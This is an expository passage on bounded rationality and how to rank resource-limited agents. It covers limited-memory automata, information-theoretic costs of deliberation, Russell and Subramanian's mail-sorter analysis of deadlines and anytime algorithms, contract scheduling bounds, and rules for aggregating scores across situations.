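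With only two states and no randomness, the agent does best by answering "99 per cent coin" until the first tails and "90 per cent coin" from then on. This rule is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 flips and 57 per cent after 200. By 500 flips it is about as accurate as chance, because even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly landed tails by then.

Randomness improves the two-state program. After a tails it switches its answer as before, but each later heads gives it a 3 per cent chance of switching back. It is right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the sequence, because it can recover from a misleading tails. The five-state counter is more accurate after 100 flips, but it has the higher net score only if a state costs less than about 0.07. Counting only states leaves out the source of randomness, so it favours agents that use one.

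Halpern and colleagues describe a model by Andrea Wilson in which an agent has a limited number of memory states and can receive more kinds of evidence. The agent must eventually decide whether the world, which does not change, is good or bad. It receives several kinds of signal, some more common in a good world and others in a bad one.

Wilson found that the best program with *N* states reacts to only two signals, the one that most strongly suggests a good world and the one that most strongly suggests a bad one. Its states form a row from 0 to *N* − 1. The good signal moves it towards 0 with some probability, and the bad signal moves it towards *N* − 1. Once it reaches either end, it hardly ever moves back.

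Because agents rarely leave the end states, two agents can see the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the world is bad, and two agents with five states each start in states 1 and 2 because their initial opinions differ slightly. The early evidence happens to point to a good world, so each moves one place, to states 0 and 1. The later evidence points to a bad world. The agent in state 0 stays there and decides that the world is good, while the other moves all the way to state 4 and decides that it is bad. The program also gives early evidence more weight than late evidence, whereas an agent with unlimited memory would reach the same conclusion whatever the order.

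In Halpern and colleagues' model, the world is either good or bad and switches between the two with a small probability each round. In each round, the agent chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky action with a positive payoff in a good world and a negative payoff in a bad one. The agent never learns its payoff, and it receives a signal about the world only when it takes the risky action.

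The proposed program's only memory is a running score from 0 to *N*. At 0 it takes the safe action, but in each round it has a fixed chance of moving to 1 and trying the risky action. At any higher score it takes the risky action. A strong favourable signal has some chance of raising the score by one, a strong unfavourable signal has some chance of lowering it by one, and weak signals have no effect.

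An agent that always knew the state of the world would take the risky action only in good rounds. Half of all rounds are good, so it would average half the good payoff. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, their program's average payoff approaches this value as *N* grows. The result requires changes in the world to become rare enough, relative to both the number of states and how often the agent tries the risky action.

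Small programs also do well. In one test, the risky action yielded 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one, and the world changed once in 1,000 rounds on average. Four signals had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a good world and the reverse in a bad one, and the program reacted only to the first and the last. Always taking the same action, or choosing at random, averages 0 per round, and a fully informed agent would average 0.5. The program averaged more than 0.15 with two states and more than 0.4 with five, so any further states could add less than 0.1 in total.

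Halpern and colleagues link the program to a contest run by the economists Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth for models that predict how people choose between safe and risky options. In the winning model, people sometimes explore but mostly repeat their last choice, and after a surprise they choose based on a small sample of past results. The automaton similarly explores from state 0, stays put unless a strong signal arrives, and keeps a score that summarises the last few strong signals. The resemblance suggests that these habits may suit an agent with little memory, but it does not show that people have them because their memory is limited.

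### Information as a cost

Some theorists charge for information, which lets them avoid choosing a model of the agent's machinery. They start from a default, meaning the probabilities with which the agent would take each action if it did not deliberate. Deliberation changes these probabilities, and the cost depends on how large the change is. If *d*(*a*) is the default probability of action *a* and *c*(*a*) its probability after deliberation, the size of the change is

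D(*c*, *d*) = Σ *c*(*a*) × ln(*c*(*a*)/*d*(*a*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and positive if they change.

Icard explains the divergence through the length of messages. Suppose someone reports each of the agent's actions in binary digits (bits), and the default makes eight actions equally likely. A code designed for the default uses three bits per action. If the agent takes one action half the time and the others less often, a code with a shorter label for the common action can use fewer bits on average, about 2.3 in Icard's example. The divergence is the difference, about 0.7 bits. The formula above gives the same amount in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

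The case for treating the divergence as a cost of deliberation rests on a few conditions that the economists Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2002. They require the cost to be zero for keeping the default and positive for any change. The cost must also vary smoothly with the probabilities, not depend on how the actions are labelled, and rise with the number of actions ruled out. Finally, choosing first between groups of actions and then within a group must have the same total cost as choosing in one stage. Arthur Hobson published a theorem in 1969 showing that any cost satisfying these conditions is proportional to the divergence.

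If the constant of proportion is 1/β, subtracting this cost from expected utility gives the score that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun use:

V(*c*) = Σ *c*(*a*) × u(*a*) − (1/β) × D(*c*, *d*)

Here u(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. Ortega and Braun derive the formula from physics. Halving the volume of a one-particle gas at constant temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. They divide the container into one compartment per action. The chance of finding the particle in a compartment represents that action's default probability before compression and its new probability afterward. The total work is the average work of compressing the individual compartments plus *kT* times the divergence. Replacing each compartment's work with minus the action's utility, and *kT* with 1/β, turns the total into minus the score.

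Icard calls that replacement a substantive reinterpretation, since it is literally true only of an agent whose actions consist of compressing a gas. Real brains and computers also use more energy than the physical minimum. Mattsson and Weibull's conditions seem to give better support, although the two-stage condition is open to doubt. A calculation that settles which group to choose from may also settle which member to choose, and the second stage would then need no further calculation.

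Suppose that an agent chooses between actions worth 1 and 0, that its default is to take each half the time, and that β is 2:

| Chooser | Takes the better action | Success | Divergence | Information cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Best noisy chooser | 88% | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| Ideal choice | 100% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

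The ideal choice has a lower net score than the noisy one because the last improvements in reliability add more to cost than to success. Going from 88 to 100 per cent adds about 0.12 to success but 0.18 to cost. If the agent takes the better action with probability *c*, then as *c* increases, success rises at a rate of 1 and cost rises at a rate of (1/β) × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The cost rate grows without limit as *c* approaches 1, so complete reliability is never best at a finite β. The best *c* is where the two rates are equal, which happens when *c*/(1 − *c*) = e^β. For β = 2, that gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent.

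With any number of actions, the best chooser takes each with a probability proportional to *d*(*a*) × e^(β × u(*a*)). Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, show that its net score is

V_best = (1/β) × ln Σ *d*(*a*) × e^(β × u(*a*))

which comes to 0.717 in the example.

The default can matter as much as the price. If an agent takes the better action 90 per cent of the time by default, always taking it costs only 0.05 and scores 0.95. If the default is 10 per cent, always taking it costs 1.15 and scores −0.15, less than the 0.10 the agent would score by keeping its default. An agent with that default scores best by taking the better action only 45 per cent of the time. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the comparison should judge the agents' defaults. If it shouldn't, all the agents need the same default.

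For a series of decisions, Icard describes a version of the cost that uses the agent's own long-run mix of actions as the default. This cost is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. It is three bits per decision for an agent that takes a different action in each of eight equally common situations, because the action reveals which situation the agent is in.

Two programs with the same default and the same behaviour always have the same information cost, however much computation each performs, which is a serious limitation in a measure of computation. In the bet on π, an agent that starts with the ten digits equally likely has an information cost of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for naming the right one, whether it is the second digit or the billionth. Icard reports that, under further assumptions, the information cost of a strategy sets a lower limit on the memory needed to carry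 it out. This claim is more modest than saying that information cost measures computation, and it does not cover running time.

A search procedure shows how much the unit matters. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that draws options at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on the option's utility. In their simulation of a search among a million options, effort rose roughly in proportion to how demanding the agent was, while each further increase in effort added less utility. The number of options made no difference as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

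The 88 per cent chooser can work in a similar way. It draws one of the two actions at random, always accepts the better one, accepts the worse one 13.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise draws again. It needs 1.76 draws on average, compared with two for the ideal agent, which accepts only the better action, and one for the default agent, which takes the first action it draws. In this example, each agent's success rate is exactly half its average number of draws. The ideal agent therefore has the highest net score if a draw costs less than 0.5, and the default agent does if a draw costs more. The 88 per cent chooser never comes first under this charge, although it does under the charge for information.

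### When the environment changes before the agent has adapted

The information score assumes that utilities stay fixed until the agent has worked out its new probabilities and acted on them. Grau-Moya and Braun calculate the loss when utilities change and the agent, which needs one time step to notice, still acts on its old probabilities. The average loss is (1/β) × D(old, new), where "new" stands for the best probabilities after the change. If the agent in the two-action example still chooses evenly when one action becomes worth 1, it gets 0.5 instead of the attainable 0.717, a loss of 0.217.

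In the simulation, the utility of one action falls by 2 and that of the other rises by 5, in four equal steps. The agent starts with even probabilities, so it gains 0.375 on average in the first step, whatever its β. With β = 5, it then takes the better action almost every time and gains about 1.25 in each remaining step, for a total of 4.13 before information costs. Without the delay in adapting, it could have scored 4.86 after those costs, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the first step. If the whole change had come at once, the agent would have gained only 1.5 on average.

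In this simulation the better action stays better, which helps an agent with a high β. Grau-Moya and Braun warn that such an agent may do badly in other environments. Suppose the actions worth 1 and 0 swap values at every step. An agent that always takes the action that was best one step ago gets 0, one that does so 88 per cent of the time averages 0.12, and the default agent averages 0.5. This ranking is the reverse of the one in a stable environment. But every agent in the model has the same delay, so the model leaves out the extra time that a more thorough computation would take.

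### Can a well-chosen cost make any behaviour look good?

Ortega and colleagues concede that for any way of choosing, someone can construct an objective that it optimises, so "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective. This gives a mathematical basis to the objection that a theorist can usually find some limits under which behaviour looks rational.

A well-known finding about human choice shows how easily this can happen. In some experiments, exactly one of two levers pays out on each trial, lever A 70 per cent of the time and lever B 30 per cent. Always pulling A would win most often, but Icard reports that people often pull A about 70 per cent of the time, a pattern called probability matching. If a win is worth 1 and the default is even, the information score makes this behaviour optimal when β is about 2.1. A β of about 1.0 would make it optimal to pull A 60 per cent of the time,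 and a β of about 5.5 would make it optimal to pull A 90 per cent of the time. Any share between a half and one fits some value of β. If theorists could also choose the default freely, they could even explain people who usually pulled B.

Icard requires β to be the same for every program. This is a weak constraint in a single experiment because one free number can fit one observed frequency, as it did with the levers. The constraint is stronger if β must also stay the same across tasks, which Icard does not require. If the levers pay out 90 and 10 per cent of the time, a β of 2.1 predicts that people will pull the better one about 84 per cent of the time. If they match again, pulling it 90 per cent of the time, the explanation fails unless β rises to about 2.7.

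A theorist could still keep the explanation by changing the measure of success. Icard shows that if the utility of a guess is the logarithm of its probability of being right, a β of 1 produces exact matching whatever the probabilities. A single conversion factor therefore constrains the explanation only when the theorist has already fixed the measure of success, the default and the quantity counted as a cost.

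Some evidence suggests that one factor can serve for different stakes but not for different amounts of time. In experiments that Icard cited, people chose less randomly when the stakes were higher or they had more time. A fixed β predicts the effect of stakes, since doubling both utilities in the two-action example would raise the best chooser's reliability from 88 to 98 per cent. It doesn't predict the effect of time, which requires β to rise when people have longer to decide. This rise may be reasonable, because spare time has less valuable alternative uses, but the theorist then needs evidence about those uses from outside the choices under study.

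An assessor who ranks agents has an easier task than a psychologist who explains them, because the assessor can decide what to count, and the cost of each unit, before any agent runs. The choice of what to count can still decide the ranking. A developer whose program chooses like the 88 per cent chooser would want cost measured in information, while a developer whose program always finds the better action would want it measured in draws, with a low cost per draw. The assessor should choose by finding out which resource the operator runs short of.

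## How time pressure reorders agents

Even when time is the only scarce resource, the ranking of agents depends on how delay is penalized. When a taxi is waiting, each extra minute adds the same amount to the fare. In an exam, delay carries no penalty until time runs out, after which further thought is worthless. A machine that must process each item before the next one arrives has an unpredictable deadline. Russell and Subramanian compare one set of programs under all three kinds of time pressure, using an automated mail sorter as their example.

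### The mail sorter

The sorter scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if a letter is still waiting when the next one arrives. Each letter is a separate episode, and the machine's total score is the sum of its scores on the letters, so a program that does better on the average letter also does better over a whole day.

The machine can read a postcode with any of several decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Russell and Subramanian treat each procedure as a black box described by two numbers. The running time *t* is how long the procedure takes to recommend a bin, and the quality *q* is the expected reward from following that recommendation. An agent program is a fixed sequence of procedures, which the machine runs one after another on the same image. No procedure uses the results of an earlier one. When time runs out or the sequence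 ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, called Fast, Medium and Slow here. Fast has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, Medium has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and Slow has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If time didn't matter, Slow would rank first and Fast last.

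### Known deadlines and steady costs

With a fixed deadline, an action has the same utility whenever the agent takes it before the deadline, and no effect afterwards. The value of a program *s* is then

V(*s*) = the highest *q* among the procedures that *s* completes by the deadline

Russell and Subramanian's first theorem is that some single procedure is always the best program here, the one with the highest quality among those short enough to meet the deadline. A longer sequence's score comes only from the best procedure it completes in time. That procedure would finish at least as early and earn the same score if it ran alone, so the sequence can't beat the best single procedure that meets the deadline.

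With a deadline of 8 seconds, the best program is Slow, which scores 0.7. Running Fast beforehand would keep Slow from finishing until the ninth second and reduce the score to 0.2. With a deadline of 4 seconds, only Fast finishes, so it ranks highest with 0.2.

If every second instead costs a fixed amount *c*, the value is

V(*s*) = the highest *q* in the sequence − *c* × total running time

The second theorem shows that a single procedure is again best, this time the one with the highest *q* − *ct*. Because no deadline interrupts the machine, it runs every procedure in the sequence but follows only one recommendation. Dropping the other procedures therefore saves time without lowering the quality.

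At a cost of 0.05 per second, Slow leads with 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. At 0.15 per second, all three procedures have a net loss, and Fast has the smallest. Each procedure adds exactly 0.1 of quality per second of running time, so the longest is best when the cost is below 0.1 per second and the shortest is best when it is above. Medium therefore never leads on its own at any steady cost. Russell and Subramanian note that no real cost can accumulate at a fixed rate forever, because utility has a finite range, but the formula is a useful approximation for short delays.

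These two kinds of pressure lead to a computation budget and a subtracted cost, both measured in time. The environment determines which form of score applies here, so the assessor doesn't have to choose.

### Uncertain deadlines

The sorter does not know when the next letter will arrive. Let P(*t*) be the probability that the deadline comes by time *t*, let *T*ᵢ be the time at which the *i*th procedure in the sequence finishes, and let *Q*ᵢ be the highest quality among the first *i* procedures. For a sequence of *m* procedures, the value is

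V(*s*) = Σ [P(*T*ᵢ₊₁) − P(*T*ᵢ)] × *Q*ᵢ

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *m*, and P(*T*ₘ₊₁) counts as 1. Each bracket is the probability that the deadline falls after one procedure finishes and before the next one does. A deadline that comes before any procedure has finished adds nothing to the score.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, Fast finishes in time on 80 per cent of letters and scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Medium finishes in time on half of them and scores 0.25, and Slow finishes on 30 per cent and scores 0.21. Medium, which never led under a steady cost, now comes first:

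| Time pressure | Fast | Medium | Slow | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 4 seconds | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| Deadline at 8 seconds | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Slow |
| Cost of 0.05 per second | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Slow |
| Cost of 0.15 per second | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.35 | Fast |
| Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Medium |

Running all three in sequence, the machine finishes Fast after 2 seconds and Medium after 7. Slow would need until the fourteenth second, which is always too late. The value is

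V = (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 0.7 = 0.25

The sequence ties with Medium alone. Running Fast first gives the machine an answer worth 0.2 during the 3 seconds before Medium alone would have finished. It also delays Medium by 2 seconds, during which the available answer is worth 0.3 less. The gain and the loss cancel because 3 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.3.

The tie disappears if Fast's quality rises slightly, to 0.3. Fast alone would then score 0.24 and Medium alone would still score 0.25, but running Fast and then Medium would score 0.30. When the deadline is uniform and both procedures can finish before its latest possible time, running a quick procedure before a slower one raises the score if the quick one has more quality per second. The argument for using a single procedure no longer works, because the machine can return Fast's answer if the deadline comes early and Medium's if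 it comes later.

All of this assumes that the machine detects the deadline and can respond at once. Russell and Subramanian call the signal that the deadline has arrived a "herald", and in the sorter it is the arrival of the next letter. They set aside deadlines that come without warning, such as the risk that a rival publishes first while a researcher is still revising a paper. Without a warning, a sequence loses its advantage. If the machine acts only when the whole program has finished, Fast followed by Medium succeeds only when the deadline falls after 7 seconds, so it scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while Medium alone still scores 0.25.

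### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a graph of the quality an agent would deliver against the deadline it is given. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, drew such profiles for a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot has a varying amount of time to study each object before it reaches the end. They coined the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can stop at any point and return an answer, which tends to be better the longer they run.

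When the three procedures run in sequence, the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds and 0.5 from 7 to 14 seconds. With a uniform deadline, the program's value is the average of its profile up to the latest possible deadline. Here that deadline is 10 seconds, so the value is (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, the same as before.

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high at every moment. A program with a dominating profile scores at least as well whatever the distribution of deadlines, so an assessor can rank the two programs without knowing that distribution. When profiles cross, the ranking depends on the deadlines. Fast followed by Medium is ahead of Medium alone from 2 to 5 seconds and behind it from 5 to 7, so it scores higher if every deadline is at 3 seconds and lower if every deadline is at 6.

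The guarantee does not hold when each second of computation carries a fixed penalty. Medium followed by Slow has a profile that dominates Medium's, because it is identical for 12 seconds and higher afterwards. But the machine runs the pair to the end, so a penalty of 0.05 per second for 12 seconds reduces the pair's score to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, while Medium alone scores 0.25.

Profiles also explain why there is always a best program that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. If a worse procedure follows a better one, the machine never uses the worse one's recommendation, and running it only delays later procedures. Removing it leaves the profile at least as high everywhere. For the same reason, a slow procedure should not come before one that is faster and at least as good. Adding a better procedure at the end never does harm when the machine has a herald, because an interruption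 leaves it with the answer it already had.

This ordering makes the best program much easier to find. With 40 procedures there are still 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ordered selections, but a designer need not examine them one by one. Russell and Subramanian's method fills in a table with the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure *i* at time *t*. For each lower-quality procedure *k* that could come just before, it takes the best value already found for a sequence ending with *k* and adds

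(*q*ᵢ − *q*ₖ) × [1 − P(*t*)]

This is the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not yet come. For 40 procedures taking 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, the work takes on the order of a million steps.

The method requires the quality of each procedure, which in practice a designer has to estimate from trials. Russell and Subramanian prove that if every learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program's value falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.05. By the same reasoning, if an assessor's estimates of two programs' values are each off by at most δ, a program that leads by more than 2δ is the better one.

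### What the simulated sorter gained

The real sorting system that inspired the example used a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter to test whether a sequence of networks would do better. They assumed that a network taking *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59 per cent after 1 second and over 99 per cent after 6. The sorter had 40 such networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. It could also reject a letter instantly, which they modelled as a procedure with zero running time. The sorter's score combined accuracy, rejection rate and sorting speed.

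The simulation compared four programs, each able to reject a letter if no network finished in time. One was the best sequence of networks and another was the best single network. The other two each picked a network by a simple rule. One took the network that would finish for 50 per cent of letters, and the other took the network that would finish for 90 per cent. The time between letters followed a Poisson distribution.

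The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7 per cent more than the single network, with the same machine and the same stock of networks. When letters came 1 to 4 seconds apart, a few short networks worked better than one longer one. When the mean gap was 7 seconds or more, the sequence gained by rejecting fewer letters, because a short network had usually produced an answer before a longer one ran out of time.

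Of the two simple rules, the 50 per cent rule did better when letters arrived quickly and the 90 per cent rule did better when they arrived slowly. The 50 per cent rule matched the best single network when the mean gap was 2 seconds or less, but did far worse once the gap exceeded 5. The 90 per cent rule did poorly at gaps of up to 3 seconds and caught up with the best single network above 4. The assumed accuracy curve explains much of this. With a mean gap of 10 seconds, the 50 per cent rule selects a 10-second network, which is almost perfectly accurate but finishes for only about half the letters. A 5-second network would be 98.9 per cent accurate and would finish for about 97 per cent of the letters.

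A further test kept the mean gap at 20 seconds but made the gaps increasingly irregular. The best sequence's performance hardly changed, while its lead over the best single network grew. This agrees with Dean and Boddy's conclusion that "one-shot" procedures, which produce nothing until a fixed time has passed, do well when the time available varies little and poorly when it varies a lot. An assessor who tests agents only at the average deadline will therefore overrate programs that commit to one long computation.

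The 7 per cent figure depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian chose rather than measured. A sequence would gain less if short networks were nearly useless. The simulation is better evidence that the ranking of programs changes with the pace of work than of how large the differences would be in a real sorting office.

### Ignoring constant factors in speed

These rankings depend on the speed of the machine. If the deadline is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds, a machine 20 per cent faster would bring Slow level with Medium, and any further increase in speed would put Slow ahead. This dependence on hardware makes the rankings of limited use to someone studying program design.

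Computer scientists deal with a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort *n* items grows in proportion to *n* log *n* or to *n*², but not whether one program takes twice as many steps as another at every size. Russell and Subramanian apply the same idea to agents and call the result asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program *l* meets the standard for a machine *M* and a set of environments **E** if there is some constant *k* such that, for every rival program *l*′,

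V(*l*, *kM*, **E**) ≥ V(*l*′, *M*, **E**)

where *kM* is the same machine running *k* times faster. The program must do at least as well as any rival once it has the faster machine, while the rival keeps the original one. A version for memory gives the program *k* times more storage instead.

With the uniform deadline, the highest value on the original machine is 0.25. Medium achieves it, so it passes with *k* = 1. Slow passes with a *k* of about 1.09, because a machine 9 per cent faster raises its score from 0.21 to 0.25. Fast fails for every *k*, because even its instant answer is worth only 0.2. The standard separates programs that only need more speed from those whose answers are not good enough at any speed.

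A worst-case version compares programs on the least favourable environment of each size or complexity *n* above some threshold *n*₀. Russell and Subramanian show that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of this version, in which the agent's reward for a correct answer shrinks as running time grows.

The program gets a faster machine rather than more time because it controls its own running time. A program that stops after 5 seconds gains nothing from permission to run for 20. Slowing down the environment would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, but a designer can usually buy a faster processor and usually can't make the letters arrive more slowly.

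### One program for every kind of time pressure

A program could meet this standard under one distribution of deadlines and fail it under another. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that meets it for a family of situations. Within a family, the available actions always rank in the same order, but the effect of delay on the score varies. One family can include fixed deadlines, uncertain deadlines and steady penalties for delay.

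The universal program is a chain of parts. Each part is a program that does well for a known deadline, and the deadlines double from one part to the next. With Fast, Medium and Slow, the deadlines can start at 1 second:

| Deadline the part is built for | Best program for that deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Nothing, because no procedure finishes |
| 2 seconds | Fast |
| 4 seconds | Fast |
| 8 seconds | Slow |

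On a machine four times faster, the universal program has Fast's answer after half a second and Slow's after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running Fast and then Medium, which is one of the best programs for the uniform deadline, gives an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7. The universal program's profile on the faster machine is at least as high as this program's at every moment.

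The factor of four comes from the doubling. Parts that use their full allowances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, the longest finished part is the one built for 4 seconds, so the program has used almost 3.75 times as long as that part needed. At the next stage the ratio is 31/8, or 3.875, and it approaches 4 without reaching it. A machine four times faster makes up for this loss, because at any time *t* it has already finished a part built for a deadline of *t* or later. If the parts meet only the coarser standard, each with its own constant, the proof requires a speedup of four times the largest of those constants.

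*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) proves, as part of a more general result, that no other schedule for a single processor can bring the factor below four. The proof concerns algorithms that need to know their running time in advance and return nothing useful if they stop early. Suppose the total time used is multiplied by *c* with each run. An interruption just before the end of a run then gives a factor of *c*²/(*c* − 1), which is 4.5 when *c* is 1.5 or 3 and has its minimum of 4 when *c* is 2. Schedules with irregular growth do no better, because their growth rate either holds steady or rises at some point, or else keeps falling towards a limit, and the same bound applies in each case.

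More processors reduce the penalty. For *m* processors, Bernstein and colleagues prove that the smallest possible ratio is

(*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*) / *m*

which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

The universal program also needs a stopping rule. With an uncertain deadline, it stops when the herald arrives. With a steady cost, there is no such signal, so Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that cost would reach. It stops as soon as one of its parts reaches that level. The program therefore isn't universal on its own under a steady cost, because someone has to work out the right level for each cost.

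### What the coarser standard hides

On equal machines, the universal program can do badly. With the uniform deadline and the original machine, it finishes Fast after 2 seconds, runs Fast again without benefit, and would finish Slow only after 11 seconds. It scores 0.16, no better than Fast alone, while Medium scores 0.25. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, it scores 0.2, while Slow scores 0.7. It still meets the asymptotic standard in both cases.

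Russell and Subramanian also ran a universal program in the simulated sorter and found that it had higher throughput and accuracy than the best program for each arrival rate. But the universal program ran on a machine four times faster, so this result illustrates the theorem and does not show which program is better. On the same faster machine, with the uniform deadline, Slow alone would score about 0.58 and the universal program about 0.55. An operator who pays for hardware or electricity would also have to subtract the cost of the extra speed from the universal program's score.

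The standard also places no upper limit on *k*. A program passes whether it needs a machine 9 per cent faster or a million times faster, although Russell and Subramanian say they would not be satisfied if *k* were enormous. The worst-case version ignores problems smaller than the threshold *n*₀, so a program could fail on every problem small enough to occur in practice and still pass.

The standard also doesn't account for knowledge of when the deadline is likely to fall. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) studies how far such knowledge can lower the ratio while keeping its worst case at 4. Every schedule that achieves this worst case doubles the length of each successive run, so a designer can only shift the whole pattern earlier or later. With a single correct prediction of the deadline, the designer can time a run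 to end exactly then, which reduces the ratio to 2. But if the deadline comes a moment earlier than predicted, that run is lost and the ratio returns to almost 4.

A probability distribution over deadlines is a less fragile guide. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the distribution can always find a doubling schedule for which the average deadline is at most 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) times the average length of the longest completed run. For some distributions, no schedule with the same worst-case guarantee does better. In the least favourable case they examine, small errors in the distribution cause only a gradual loss. All these schedules differ by less than a factor of four, so they count as equal under the asymptotic standard, even though an operator with regular deadlines could get nearly twice as much useful computation from one as from another.

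## Combining scores from many situations

An operator often needs one agent for several kinds of work, and the agent that does best at one kind may do badly at another. In the invented example, with 0.005 deducted from the score for each step, Sampler has the highest net score on yes-or-no questions, 0.85. Suppose the same three programs also have to answer questions with ten possible answers each. Exact still gets every question right in 100 steps. Sampler, still taking 10 steps, is now right only 35 per cent of the time, and Guess, which always gives the same answer, is right 10 per cent of the time. Exact has the highest net score on these questions, 0.50.

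To decide which program is best overall, an assessor needs a rule for combining the scores. The table shows the results of three rules. Regret is how far a program's score falls below the best program's score in the same situation.

| Program | Yes-or-no questions | Ten-option questions | Average with equal weights | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
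| Sampler | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Guess | 0.595 | 0.095 | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.405 |

### Averages, worst cases, regret and dominance

Russell and Subramanian's measure uses a weighted average, which counts each situation in proportion to its probability. If a fraction *p* of the questions are yes-or-no, Sampler averages 0.30 + 0.55*p*, while Exact averages 0.50 whatever *p* is. Sampler therefore scores higher when *p* is above 4/11, or about 36 per cent. An assessor who knows only that at least half the questions are yes-or-no can still rank Sampler first, but one who thinks *p* could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent can't rank the two.

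Ranking by worst score needs no probabilities. It puts Exact first, because Exact never scores below 0.50 and Sampler can score as low as 0.30. This method suits an operator who could not recover from one bad result. For most others, it discards too much information. A program that scored 0.51 on both kinds of question would rank above one that scored 0.99 on yes-or-no questions and 0.50 on the rest.

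Regret doesn't need probabilities either. Exact falls 0.35 short of Sampler on yes-or-no questions, and Sampler falls 0.20 short of Exact on ten-option ones. The usual rule, minimax regret, is to choose the program whose largest regret is smallest, which is Sampler. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene points out that even someone who accepts this rule when probabilities are unknown should not insist on it when they are known.

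A drawback of regret is that the order of two programs can depend on a third. Suppose someone adds a specialist program that scores 0.80 on ten-option questions and 0 on yes-or-no questions. Sampler's largest regret rises to 0.50 while Exact's stays at 0.35, so Exact overtakes Sampler although neither program has changed.

Adding the ideal agent has the same effect. It scores 1.00 on both kinds of question, which raises the largest regret to 0.50 for Exact, 0.70 for Sampler and 0.905 for Guess. Measuring programs against the ideal agent never changes their order within one situation, but it can change which program comes first across several, even though no operator could have chosen the ideal agent.

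Dominance gives the fewest verdicts. Sampler dominates Guess because it scores higher on both kinds of question. Exact beats both rivals on ten-option questions and loses to both on yes-or-no questions, so dominance does not rank it against either. Before costs, Exact has the highest success on both kinds of question and Sampler the next highest, so dominance would rank all three programs. Charging for computation removes two of the three verdicts. (An agent that used Sampler for yes-or-no questions and Exact for the rest would dominate all three programs if it could tell the questions apart for free.)

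The other three rules rank any two programs that don't tie, but they require a point to be worth the same in every situation. Dominance compares scores only within each situation, so it still works when nobody can say how many right answers to easy questions are worth one right answer to a hard one.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the weighted average to every environment that a computer program can describe. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent receives rewards as it acts, and those from any one environment add up to at most 1, which puts all environments on the same scale. The agent's score is

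Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment and V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. The measure mainly rewards success in simple environments.

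When there are infinitely many environments, some must get more weight than others. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite list. If every environment had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity.

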